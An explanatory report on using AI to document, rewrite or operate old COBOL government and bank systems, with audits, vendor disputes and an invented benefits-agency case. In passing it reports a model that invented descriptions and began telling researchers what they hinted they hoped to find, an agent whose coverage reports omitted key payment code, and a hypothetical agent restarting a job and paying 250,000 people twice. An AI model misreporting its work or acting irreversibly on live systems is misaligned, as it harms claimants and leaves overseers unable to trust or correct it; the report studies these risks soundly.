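# Using AI to automate old critical systems that no one fully understands

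## Old critical systems and the four ways AI is applied to them

A legacy system is old software that an organisation still uses although most of the knowledge behind its design has been lost. Many legacy systems are also critical systems, whose failure can endanger people, stop an essential service or cause large financial harm. Tax collection, state pensions, bank accounts, air traffic control and some dams depend on such software. Much of it is written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and runs on mainframes, the large central computers that banks and governments use to process large volumes of transactions very reliably. Mainframes do much of their work in batch jobs, which are programs that run on a schedule and process many records at once, such as a nightly payment run.

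Organisations have to change these systems because laws change, vendors withdraw support and attackers find security flaws. They hesitate because few people, sometimes none, can predict what a change will do. In 2025 and 2026, governments and software companies proposed giving part of this work to AI, mostly large language models, which learn from text and code and can produce both. How well this can work depends on what knowledge the organisation has lost, how much of that knowledge the old software still contains, and which of several different jobs the AI does.

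### How much legacy software there is

Governments define legacy systems differently. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) calls a system legacy if it is an end-of-life product, out of supplier support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective, or otherwise above an acceptable level of risk. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that American agencies have no common definition. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) records that the Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when the department has scheduled it for retirement within three years. A system that nobody plans to retire would not meet that definition, however old. The oldest system in GAO's final list is a 60-year-old defence contract system, for which the department had no modernisation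 plan.

None of these definitions depends on whether anyone still understands the software. The official figures measure age, vendor support and risk, so they are at best an indirect measure of lost knowledge.

With that caution, GAO's count is the most detailed American one. GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems most in need of modernisation, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes such as age, programming language and security weaknesses. The 11 with the highest scores were between about 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated languages, and seven had known security vulnerabilities that only modernisation could remove. Old programs often run on new hardware. For example, a 59-year-old tax processing system at the Treasury runs on hardware no more than a year old.

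Agencies chose which systems to report, so the 69 can't be used to estimate the total, and GAO calls the full extent of federal legacy technology unknown. Its earlier audits give proportions for two areas. In 2024 it reported that 105 of 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially so, and in 2023 that a third of the tax service's applications, 259 of them, were legacy, with ages from 25 to 64 years. Replacement is slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten most critical systems GAO singled out in 2019.

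The UK government review estimates that legacy technology made up 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. The share ranged from 10% to 60% across individual organisations and from about 10% to 70% across police forces. These are mostly survey estimates, and about 15% of respondents could not give one, so the two-point rise means little. Government assessors give a red rating to systems where failure is both likely and damaging, and they identified several systems whose failure could threaten health, safety or life. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed systems were rated red, a figure that City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* dates to January 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government*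 (2023), the Police National Computer, the main database of criminal records, dates from 1974 and is still in use.

Better counts of legacy systems are coming slowly. The Government Digital Service promised fuller data on British legacy technology for June 2026, then moved the date to autumn (*Understanding our digital systems*). In the United States, a bill that reached the House in April 2026 would require agencies to list every legacy system they use, according to *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), a page by the government contractor CGI. Banks have old systems too. Pape reports in *ECB tells banks* that the European Central Bank has told the banks it supervises to replace end-of-life technology.

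### An invented benefits system

Real systems of this kind rarely have public figures for everything one would want to calculate, so this report uses an invented national benefits system as an example. The system has 6 million lines of COBOL and makes 10 million payments a month. Someone updates the benefit rates once a year, and two staff members know how the system works. Real systems of this type exist. In 2016, GAO described the system that determines American retirement benefits as 162 subsystems written in COBOL.

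### How an organisation forgets its own software

Retirement is the most obvious cause of lost knowledge. GAO found that agencies struggle to hire people who know COBOL and may pay a premium for those they find. Outsourcing also causes losses, because contractors take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. According to the UK government review, 55% of public digital spending in 2023 went to contractors, managed services and consultants. The review also identifies temporary staffing as an obstacle to keeping institutional knowledge.

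Patches also make old systems hard to understand. Each new law or court ruling adds a business rule, a condition or calculation that decides an outcome, such as who receives a payment and how much. Suppose that in 1994 a programmer on the invented system responded to a court ruling by adding an exception for widows whose claims straddled two tax years. The memo that explained the exception has disappeared, but the exception still decides payments. Someone who reads the code today can tell that the program treats these claims differently, but not whether the law still requires it to or whether the programmer misread the ruling in the first place.

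Other systems come to rely on behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose the benefits system sends its payment file to a bank in order of claimant number, only because a sorting routine from the 1980s left it that way. The bank's program, written later, depends on that order, though no document mentions it. A replacement that pays every claimant the right amount, but in a different order, could still stop the payments. Engineers who replace such a system therefore aim for behavioural equivalence, which means that the new software gives the same outputs and side effects as the old for every input that can occur. Written requirements cover less, because they leave out the unintended behaviour.

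*From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes a real system where all of this had happened. It had about 350 user screens, more than 650 database tables and 1,200 stored procedures (small programs kept inside the database). The source code for 45 compiled components was missing, and the live machine held several versions of the same file under confusing names. Thousands of people used the system daily, but hardly anyone could explain its business logic beyond what occasional support work required.

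### Whether the lost knowledge can be recovered

The classic pessimistic answer comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

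His main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, lengthy design documents and the first group's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design and discussed at length in the documents. The first group spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had maintained the compiler without the first group's help, that structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

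Naur concluded from such cases that a programmer who holds the theory of a program has three abilities that documents cannot replace. The programmer can explain which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why each piece is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur held that no set of rules can capture this resemblance, just as none can capture the likeness between faces or tunes.

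In Naur's terms, a program therefore dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone needs a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. The invented benefits system needs a modification every year, when the rates are updated, and two resignations would be enough to leave nobody able to make it intelligently. Naur called revival from documents alone "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he said only that revival is at best costly and that the new team's theory may differ from the old one and conflict with the code. He advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

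Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who invented literate programming (writing a program as an explanation for human readers), accepted most of this. But Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, quotes him as believing that better documentation can convey everything that maintenance requires. Miller sides with Naur, arguing that having a theory is partly a matter of knowing how to do something, and that someone could learn every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle.

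That defence shows that a text is not itself a skill, but it leaves open whether a capable reader could acquire the skill with the text, a running copy of the program and time to practise, which is how people learn much of mathematics. Naur's point about faces and tunes is also dated, because computers now recognise both by learning from examples rather than following written rules. His argument therefore no longer establishes that only a human can hold a program's theory, though it does not follow that a language model holds one.

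Two papers extend this dispute to AI. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) notes that, on Naur's view, a coding model cannot learn a program's theory, which leaves the programmer solely responsible for it. The paper then sides with Knuth, arguing that well-composed prose can convey the theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and claims the opposite of Naur. It argues that coding models retain nothing between sessions, so the theory must be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect, run and verify it. Both arguments fit new software best, because its programmers can still choose to write the theory down, a choice nobody made for a COBOL program from the 1960s.

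For old systems, the better reply to Naur is that code and running behaviour are evidence, no matter who wrote the code or how badly. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan tested this on the system with the missing source code. They gave an unnamed language model the screens, the database and the disassembled machine instructions, and had it reconstruct a specification for one part of the system's functionality. For one workflow, they narrowed more than 4,000 functions to about 40. The model made some things up, and when they accidentally revealed what they hoped to find, it began reporting that. They therefore recorded where each statement came from, checked it against independent sources, and went through the result with administrators and users. They report high confidence in the specification. However, they work for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells such projects, and they never applied their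 method to the rest of the system because the client gave the full job to another firm.

Even taken at face value, the experiment addresses only part of Naur's list. With enough effort, code and behaviour can reveal what a system does, but they are much weaker evidence of why it does it. The users who confirmed the intended functionality supplied information that the binaries could not. In the invented system, a model could find the widows' exception and describe it exactly, but whether to keep it is a question for a benefits lawyer. Naur's advice to start afresh is also harder to follow here than with a compiler, because a compiler's language is defined separately from the program, while a business rule that survives only in code would be lost if the code were discarded.

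### The four uses of AI

The word "automate" covers four different uses of AI on old systems, and a mistake does different damage in each.

In **reading and documenting**, a model reads code, screens and data and describes the rules it finds. This changes nothing in the live system, but a false description can mislead the organisation about its own software, and the error may stay hidden for years, until somebody acts on it. When Palanisamy and Thiagarajan gave the model functions in large batches, many of the descriptions sounded alike, and only cross-checking showed that they were made up.

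**Rewriting** replaces the old code with new code, often working from a description of the old code. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition*, Paul Holland, chief technology officer of the migration company Astadia, explains that one AI tool usually derives a specification from the COBOL and another writes a Java program to match it. Any rule missing from the specification will also be missing from the Java. The typical failure is a silent error, which is a wrong result without a crash, warning or failed test. If a rewrite of the invented benefits system got one payment in 10,000 wrong, it would make 1,000 wrong payments a month while every screen looked normal.

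Some rewriting tools also change behaviour on purpose. The Paypers' *Thought Machine and AWS partner* describes a service for banks that extracts the intent of old mainframe code, merges hundreds of redundant product variations into fewer, and generates new Python code and its tests. The companies say it can cut years of work to days. Merging products can be sensible, but a customer whose old account differed in some small way may have their interest calculated differently. Tests based on the merged specification would not catch this, so the bank's reviewers, who must approve the result, would have to notice it. The new platform is also a risk. Agustin Huerta of the IT services firm Globant told IT Brew that the bigger challenge is to find infrastructure as reliable as the mainframe.

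Holland says that people still lead these projects and that the work is not yet autonomous. In **operating through an agent**, the work becomes autonomous, at least for a time. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or changing files, over many steps. On a live system, its mistakes take effect at once. Suppose the invented system spreads its 10 million monthly payments over 20 nights, 500,000 a night, and one night's batch job stops halfway. If the system has no guard against duplicates and an agent restarts the job from the beginning, it pays 250,000 people twice before the office opens. The agent could make this mistake even after reading the code correctly, simply because it didn't know something that one of the two experienced staff members would have known, that this job must resume from where it stopped.

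**Controlling equipment** means using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor or move physical things such as pumps, breakers and signals. One of the 11 systems on GAO's list supports the operation of certain dams and power plants. The system and its oldest hardware are 23 years old, and vendors no longer support any of its hardware, software or operating systems. The AI may be a language model or a much narrower program that predicts a load and adjusts a setting. With either, an error or a correct command that arrives too late can damage machinery or injure people. Engineers can often roll back a failed software change by restoring the previous system and data, but a rollback will not repair a turbine or recover water that has already gone over a spillway.

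## Deciding whether to use AI and what to permit

An organisation considering a proposal to use AI on an old system has several alternatives. It can leave the software alone and keep paying for the people and machines the software needs. It can document the software without changing it. It can wrap the software, putting a modern interface in front of it so that websites and apps can use it while the COBOL code stays the same. It can replace the system piece by piece, with old and new parts working together for years, or rewrite the whole system and switch over at once. It can also keep the old software and have an AI agent operate it.

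These options solve different problems. A wrapper gives claimants a better website but doesn't make the benefit rules any clearer. Documentation helps new staff but does nothing about hardware that a vendor no longer supports. Piecemeal replacement limits the damage from any one mistake, but two systems must share data correctly for a long time. A full rewrite avoids that period, but many untried interactions then happen at once, which the consultancy BCG says is why such switches often fail. An agent can run jobs at night when nobody is available, but it doesn't help the organisation understand its software.

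Sellers tend to list fewer options. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) names four: moving the COBOL unchanged to cheaper infrastructure, restructuring it without changing its behaviour, rewriting it in a modern language, and replacing it with a commercial product. The list omits leaving the system where it is. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent, and argues that AI improves the economics of rewriting the most. A buyer should therefore start from the problem it needs to solve. If two experts will soon retire, for example, a quick translation into Java will not solve the problem, because someone will still have to understand the Java code.

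### Social Security and air traffic control

The most ambitious public proposal concerned the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to almost 70 million people. In March 2025, Kelly's WIRED article *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was assembling a group to move the agency's systems entirely off COBOL within months. The article relied on unnamed sources. Moving that fast would probably have required generative AI.

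The SSA had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, ten times as many as the invented benefits system. Translating and checking them all in six months would mean handling more than 300,000 lines a day. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden (2025), wrote to the agency's commissioner that an error affecting 0.1% of payments could interrupt benefits for almost 70,000 people. They assumed that error rate rather than estimating it, but the arithmetic holds for any system of this size.

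The agency had already begun a slower, five-year plan to replace its core systems in 2017. After the pandemic began in 2020, it turned to projects that the public would see, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language*. Ernst & Young then audited the programme for the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024). The auditors found that the agency had no approved strategy for replacing or retiring legacy systems and no sufficient process for tracking them. In some cases, the agency had not determined whether its projects met their goals for cost and return. GAO also found that the agency had no process for regularly reviewing the performance of systems already in operation. With those gaps, the agency would struggle to judge whether a fast migration had worked.

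The fate of the DOGE plan is unclear. By April 2025, Bloomberg was describing a much slower three-year, $1 billion upgrade with AI assistance, according to Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*. In June 2026, the commissioner's *Statement for the Record* (Bisignano, 2026) gave Congress a long list of achievements and goals that covered the website, telephone waiting times and claims backlogs but did not mention COBOL. In October he said that the agency was rapidly expanding its use of AI, but FOX 5 DC's *Social Security boss predicts 'another 90 years' for program* does not mention replacing the core code. The agency may have cancelled the migration, reduced it or continued it quietly. It is unlikely to have finished it, because the commissioner would probably have included that in his list of achievements.

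In MS NOW's *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration*, the former government technologist Waldo Jaquith argued that the agency should instead modernise continuously, starting with its users' most urgent needs, and keep COBOL on mainframes wherever that combination works. Although COBOL is old, its international standard was last updated in 2023. Jaquith was also certain that the DOGE plan would fail, citing decades of experience with other systems but no figures.

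In May 2025, the US Department of Transportation announced a plan to replace much of the Federal Aviation Administration's ageing air traffic control system by the end of 2028. The plan centred on new equipment, such as fibre-optic lines, radios and radars, along with new software for controllers. It does not depend on a language model translating old code, so its success or failure will provide little evidence about using AI to rewrite such code. If the agency later wants an AI tool to forecast traffic or advise controllers, it will need to decide on that separately, because the tool's mistakes would affect aircraft already in the air.

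### The dispute between Anthropic and IBM

The economic case for AI depends on which part of a modernisation project costs the most. In its post of 23 February 2026, Anthropic argued that projects had stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. It wrote that Claude Code can trace how programs call one another, find files through which one program silently affects another, and describe workflows that nobody remembers, so teams could modernise in "quarters instead of years". The post gives no measurements from a finished migration, and joint marketing with the consultancy Deloitte in Anthropic's *Partner Series* promises weeks. In the post, Anthropic is more careful about responsibility. It leaves engineers to decide which components to move first and whether the tests are good enough, and advises them to begin with a single component.

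IBM's shares closed nearly 13.2% lower that day, their worst fall since October 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*. The fall reflects what investors expected of IBM's profits and is not evidence that the tool works.

IBM replied the same day with *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), which argued that translating code is not the same as modernising a platform. A mainframe program relies on surrounding software and hardware for its transactions, data storage, security and recovery, and an organisation that leaves the mainframe must rebuild all of that. In the invented system, a Java program might calculate every payment correctly and still be unusable, because the system must also stop two programs from changing the same claim at once, recover a half-finished job, and send 500,000 payments before morning.

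Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, has an obvious interest in customers staying on mainframes. His argument is also weaker for the roughly 40% of COBOL that, by his own figure, runs on other machines. But the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. IBM also sells an AI tool for reading COBOL, and Thomas cites a social insurance organisation where it cut the time to find superfluous code from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. Both companies therefore claim that AI makes old code much faster to analyse, but they disagree about how much of the whole job is analysis.

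The disagreement matters because the saving depends on how much of a project's budget goes on understanding the code. Suppose AI cuts that cost by 80%. If understanding makes up 60% of the budget, the total falls by 48%. If it makes up only 10%, because most of the money goes on data, infrastructure and testing, the total falls by 8%. Neither company has supported its position with a breakdown of real project budgets. BCG claims savings of 25% to 35%, which would fit a share between these two, but it sells this work and does not publish the data behind its range. An organisation can get a better estimate from what it spent on each stage of its own last large project.

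Even a large saving may not justify the work. In VentureBeat's *IBM's $40B stock wipeout is built on a misconception*, Gartner analyst Matt Brasier says that COBOL modernisation has been technically solved for some time, and that the obstacle is high cost for a low return. On that view, the announcement gave companies little more than a reason to recalculate the return on projects they had postponed.

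Vendors of rule-based translators object to generative AI for a different reason. It may write the same operation in different ways in different places, and a reviewer then has to check each place separately. Brasier, who does not speak for these vendors, makes the same criticism. The vendors' own tools convert each COBOL construct according to a fixed rule, so the same input always produces the same output. If a tester finds that a rule rounds pennies wrongly, an engineer can fix every instance by correcting the rule and running the translator again. However, these vendors are defending their own products, and consistent output can still be wrong, since a faulty rule repeats its mistake throughout the program. Translating construct by construct can also leave the organisation with Java that is as hard to follow as the COBOL was.

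A project can use both methods, and Brasier says the leading tools combine them. BCG describes an unnamed organisation where only about 30% of AI-generated code changes were accurate over the first 12 months. The team then used conventional software to map how each application worked and gave the model that map, and accuracy rose to 85%. BCG does not define accuracy, so the figures can't be used to predict another project's results, but they are a reason to ask a vendor which parts of its tool follow fixed rules and which rely on a model.

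### What delay costs

Leaving a system alone also carries risks. Ernst & Young's audit lists lost vendor support, security holes, scarce skills and rising prices. An organisation can often pay for extended hardware support and can isolate a vulnerable machine for a while, but it has no similar remedy for losing what a retired employee knew.

Suppose each of the two experts on the invented benefits system has a 20% chance of leaving each year, independently of the other. The chance that at least one leaves within three years is about 74%, and the chance that both do is about 24%. Thoughtworks' *Beyond the mainframe* describes a real example of this problem, an American life insurance company whose four million lines of old code still depended on maintainers nearing retirement.

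Waiting also has advantages, because the tools are improving. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's own COBOL tests, though he regards translation as only half the challenge. A rewrite that starts in two years may therefore be cheaper and better than one that starts now. But it may be impossible to interview the two experts by then, which is a reason to record their knowledge now, even if the organisation postpones every other decision.

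Large national estimates are little help in working out what another year's delay would cost one agency. Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* repeats an industry estimate that technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts and quick fixes in software, costs American companies $1.5 trillion. That figure covers far more than legacy systems, and no one can derive a single agency's costs from it. The article gives a more concrete example in Southwest Airlines, whose 20-year-old scheduling system broke down in 2022 and stranded passengers on nearly 17,000 flights.

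The same article reports that Edward Anderson and two colleagues interviewed dozens of programmers about using AI on old software. Anderson warns that models learn from flawed code and tend to add more technical debt per line than experienced engineers do. Interviews cannot measure how much more, but they give a reason to doubt that new code will automatically be easier to maintain.

The case for urgency also varies between organisations. A guide from Anthropic calls the decision not to rebuild old systems a "fundamental threat" to a company's competitive advantage, but a national benefits agency has no competitors. BCG, which would profit from more modernisation, acknowledges that many legacy systems still work, paid for themselves long ago and cost relatively little to run. It is more useful to compare starting now with starting in a year, because almost any project looks worthwhile when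 a new system is compared with the eventual collapse of the old one.

### How often large replacements fail

People who argue for caution often quote a failure rate, and many of these rates have no traceable source. BCG, for instance, writes that budgets for large programmes sometimes grow two to four times, without saying which programmes or how many. A usable rate needs a known sample and a definition of failure, because finishing a year late, being abandoned and stopping people's pensions are different kinds of failure.

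Better evidence exists for IT projects in general. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%. An agency that budgets $100 million for a replacement should ask whether it could afford $300 million.

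That study predates AI coding tools and covers many kinds of IT project, so it does not give a failure rate for replacing legacy systems, with or without AI. GAO's count of completed modernisations does not give one either, since an unfinished project may still succeed. Disasters such as the British bank TSB's failed migration in 2018 show how bad the outcome can be, but not how likely it is. Any precise probability of failure for an AI-assisted replacement is therefore a guess.

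### Rating three proposals

The organisation can still ask what would happen if a proposal went wrong, even without a reliable failure rate. Suppose the head of the invented benefits agency receives three proposals. In the first, a model would document the COBOL from a copy, with no access to the live system. In the second, AI would rewrite a single batch job that calculates a heating supplement for 200,000 claimants. In the third, an agent would watch the nightly payment run and restart any job that stopped.

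The agency rates each proposal on how severe a plausible error would be, whether staff could reverse it, whether they would detect it in time, and how much expertise remains to deal with it.

| | Document the code | Rewrite the supplement job | Let an agent restart jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low until staff act on a false description | Moderate: wrong amounts for some of 200,000 people | High: 250,000 duplicate payments in one night |
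| Reversibility | High: staff correct the text | High before the new job goes live, lower afterwards | Low once the bank has the payment file |
| Detectability | Moderate: experts can check only part of the text | High while the old job still runs | Low before morning |
| Remaining expertise | Two people, with limited time | Two people, enough for one job | Two people, normally asleep |
| Verdict | Permit now | Permit building and comparison, but no live payments | Refuse control, permit advice |

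The agency should not add these ratings into a total score, because good documentation of the nightly run would not make duplicate payments any easier to recover.

The agency can let AI write **documentation** because errors in it do no immediate harm, but the work is limited by how fast experts can check it. If an expert can check the description of 2,000 lines in an hour, all six million lines would take 3,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for both employees. They should therefore start with the rules that decide who receives money and how much. The decision would change if another team planned to generate new code directly from unchecked descriptions, since an error in a description could then lead to a wrong payment. It would also change if the code contained claimants' details or passwords and the model ran on an outside company's computers. The agency would then have to remove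 that material or run a model on its own machines.

**Rewriting the supplement job** is acceptable as an experiment because the agency can check the new job against the old one. In a parallel run, both versions would process the same claims and staff would investigate every difference, while claimants still received the amounts from the old job. Mistakes would become harder to undo after cutover, when the new job takes over live work. The agency can top up an underpayment, but an overpayment is harder to recover if the pensioner has already spent it.

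This verdict depends on the supplement job being as separate as it looks. In the Thoughtworks trial, the insurer supplied 20,000 lines of code for one process, but dependencies expanded the scope to 160,000. If the supplement job turned out to share files with the main payment run, the agency would have to assess the two together. It should also refuse if it could not run the old and new versions side by side, or if the comparison would end before the annual rate change, when their results are most likely to differ. A job that only printed address labels would need much less caution.

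Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, recommended a similar trial to VentureBeat's readers. In it, a buyer tries tools on one well-defined piece of work and compares their maps of dependencies, the business rules they recover, their tests and the performance of the new code. The agency could include a rule-based translator in that comparison. It should set the pass mark before seeing any results, so that nobody can lower it after spending the money.

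**The live agent** is unsuitable mainly because its errors would take effect before anyone could step in. The agency could still let it read the logs, identify the stopped job and phone an employee with a recommendation. This would be somewhat slower, but someone who knew the job would give the command.

Several changes to the surrounding system could justify permitting the agent to do more. The payment software could reject any second payment to the same claimant for the same period. The agency could hold the payment file for six hours before sending it to the bank, so that staff could inspect it in the morning. The two experts could list the jobs that are safe to restart from the beginning, and ordinary software could block the agent from restarting any others. The agency could take all of these measures with its current model and would still need them with a more capable one.

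The agency should reopen all three decisions if either expert resigns. With one expert left, documentation becomes more urgent, but only half as much expert time is available to check it. If both leave, the agency should stop the rewrite before cutover, because nobody could tell whether a difference between the old and new versions was a fault or a forgotten rule. Managers may be most tempted to use the agent then, because no one would be left to run the system at night, but there would also be no one who could list the safe restarts.

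## Finding out what the old system does

The head of the invented benefits agency can let AI document the COBOL now, and every later stage depends on how complete that documentation is. First, staff list what exists and who uses it. Next, an ordinary program called a parser maps the code, and the team records what the live system does. A language model then drafts the business rules in plain English. Finally, people check the drafts against the code, the recordings and what the remaining experts remember. The team needs several kinds of evidence because each misses different things.

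| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules, job logs and file transfers | Which programs run, when, and who receives their output | What happens inside a program |
| Parsed code | Every paragraph, condition and constant, including those that rarely run | Which branches real claims take |
| Recorded behaviour | Actual order, rounding and side effects | Anything that did not happen during the recording |
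| Staff and users | Why a rule exists, and what people do by hand | Rules that everyone has forgotten |

### Listing what runs and who depends on it

The inventory covers programs, schedules, data files and the people or systems that use the output. It should start from the machine's records, because old documents describe how someone once intended the system to work. On a mainframe, those records include the job control language (JCL), the instructions that specify which programs run, in what order and on which files. File transfer logs show who receives the results. In the invented system, the logs would show that a bank collects the payment file, so the team would learn that it must ask the bank about the order of the records in that file.

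Even finding the right copy of a program can take some investigation. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan examined a system in which some components were only proxies that passed calls on to a real component with the same name. They checked timestamps and the Windows registry, a database of settings, to work out which files the live system used.

### Mapping the code

A parser reads source code using the language's grammar, as a compiler does, and produces the same output every time it runs on the same code. For COBOL it can list every paragraph (a named block of code), every jump from one paragraph to another, every call to another program, and every file and field that each paragraph reads or changes.

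A language model given a single program cannot see most of what that program depends on. HKU SPACE's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a reposted vendor article, lists copybooks (shared definitions), subroutines, shared files and JCL (the scripts that run batch jobs) as parts that lie outside the program. The model's description will look reasonable for the code it was given but omit any behavior that depends on these other parts.

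Some of the missing information is in the same program, but far from the paragraph that uses it. COBOL keeps its data definitions in one division and its instructions in another. Suppose a paragraph in the benefits system moves a weekly amount into a field with room for three digits before the decimal point. An amount of 1,012.50 becomes 12.50. Anyone summarizing the paragraph alone would write that it copies the weekly amount and would miss the dropped digit, because the field's size is defined in the other division.

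*CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by retrieving the relevant definitions, having one small model explain them and having a second write the summary. On COBOL from a real company, the system scored about 8% higher for completeness and about 4% higher for accuracy than the far larger model the company was using. It runs on an organisation's own computers, so it suits an agency that cannot send its code to an outside company.

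The map also has gaps. If a program reads the name of the next program from a data file, the parser finds the call but not which program is called. According to the article that HKU SPACE reposted, the same COBOL code can behave differently under different compilers, for example in how it rounds numbers.

### Recording live behaviour

The team can fill those gaps by logging which paragraphs of code run, keeping copies of input and output files, and tracking changes to the database. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan used change data capture, which logs every database change, to connect actions on the screen with the tables they altered. They could only partly enable it in the old environment, but even the partial logs helped.

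A recording made in March won't include the annual rate update, and the widows' exception might affect only a dozen claims a year. The team should therefore record at least one full yearly cycle, though a branch that never ran in that time may still be needed. Old systems also keep obsolete rules that nobody removed, according to Swimm, a company that sells tools for understanding legacy code. Staff may know which rules the agency still needs. They may also know about steps that aren't in any program, such as a job that someone reruns by hand every December with a changed setting.

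### Drafting and checking the rules

The language model should receive one unit of code at a time, together with the definitions and called routines that the parser has found. It should return each rule with its conditions, its result and the source lines it came from. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes such an inventory and separates explicit rules, which appear as conditions in the code, from implicit ones, which follow from default values or error handling. For example, if the benefits system sets a missing disability code to zero, and zero means the lowest rate, that default is an implicit rule.

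The amount of code given to the model at once matters. When Palanisamy and Thiagarajan loaded every function together, the model ran out of space in its context window (the amount of text it can handle at a time), even though that window held a million tokens, or word fragments. When they gave it one function at a time, they could neither verify the translations nor connect them. They made progress by following a single workflow. They used a table name in the program's text strings to find one function, then traced the calls up through its callers.

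*From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at the consultancy Cognizant. Conventional analysis finds the candidate rules, and the model phrases them and reconciles conflicts. The system produced 1,612 rules from 14 Java services. To check them, the team compared rules from five services with engineers' notes on more than 100 software defects, which the system had not been given, and found matches for 115 rules. The matches are good evidence that those 115 rules exist, but they can't show how many rules are missing, and the team acknowledges that its coverage figures do not verify completeness.

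The paper also allows one hour of human review per service. With an average of 115 rules per service, a reviewer would have about 31 seconds for each, too little to compare a rule with its code. Cognizant's claimed cost saving of more than 98% depends on that one-hour figure and on a modelled, not observed, cost of doing the work by hand. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* (Kalohia, 2026) reports a much smaller gain, in which a parser and a language model made analysis of 3.4 million lines of old code 3.2 to 3.3 times faster. Kalohia is not a neutral source either, because he or she co-wrote *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025) about a platform that the services company EPAM offers.

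Ordinary software can first check that every number in a drafted rule occurs in the cited lines, and that every condition leading to a calculation appears in the rule. The team can then test whether the rule predicts what the system paid on recorded claims. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan required at least two independent sources for each hypothesis, such as a screen and a stored procedure. The two experts at the benefits agency would then spend their limited time on disagreements and questions of purpose.

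### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own coverage

A parser lists the system's paragraphs, which gives a total to check a coding agent's report against. Many people would skip the parser and ask the agent to explore the system. The agent opens a file, decides from its contents what to open next, and stops when it judges that it has enough. Its log shows what it read but not the total, so neither the agent nor its user can tell from the log how much is left. If a parser lists 400 paragraphs and the agent's report covers 300, someone can identify the other 100 by name and give them to a model one by one.

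The best-known test of this problem came from Swimm, soon after Anthropic published its claims about COBOL in February 2026. In *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, Rosenbaum reports that his team ran Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 on two programs that calculate payments for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. One covers hospice care (4,692 lines) and the other covers outpatient care (18,835 lines). The team ran the agent three times on each program, with no shared memory between runs, using a prompt of about 800 words that told it to make four passes.

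The agent's output mentioned 69% to 86% of the paragraphs in the hospice program and 24% to 35% of those in the outpatient program. This measure is generous, because a paragraph counted as mentioned if its name appeared anywhere in the output. It can also be too strict, because some COBOL paragraphs only mark the end of a block and contain no rule. But the worst omission was the outpatient program's main payment paragraph, whose 70 lines determine whether Medicare pays a claim and cap the patient's share. The agent extracted no rules from it in any of the three runs.

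The number of rules from the outpatient program ranged from 140 to 226. The higher figure is 61% above the lower one, although Rosenbaum calls it a 42% spread without explaining the calculation. The run with the most rules also had the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts. One limit appeared as $1,300 when the code had $1,288. Swimm audited 280 rules from the best run on the hospice program, so the agent found more rules there than in any run on the outpatient program, which is four times as long. The programs differ, but this again suggests that the agent left much of the outpatient program unread or compressed it heavily.

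In the audit of those 280 rules, Swimm found 20 with meaningless descriptions, 7 with wrong attributions and 11 with missing conditions. If no rule had two faults, about 86% had none of these faults. Rosenbaum's example of a missing condition shows how much damage such an omission could do. The code calculates a payment rate when the revenue code is 0652, the number of units is greater than zero, and the number of units is below 32. The rate is 98.19 multiplied by a local wage index, plus 44.72.

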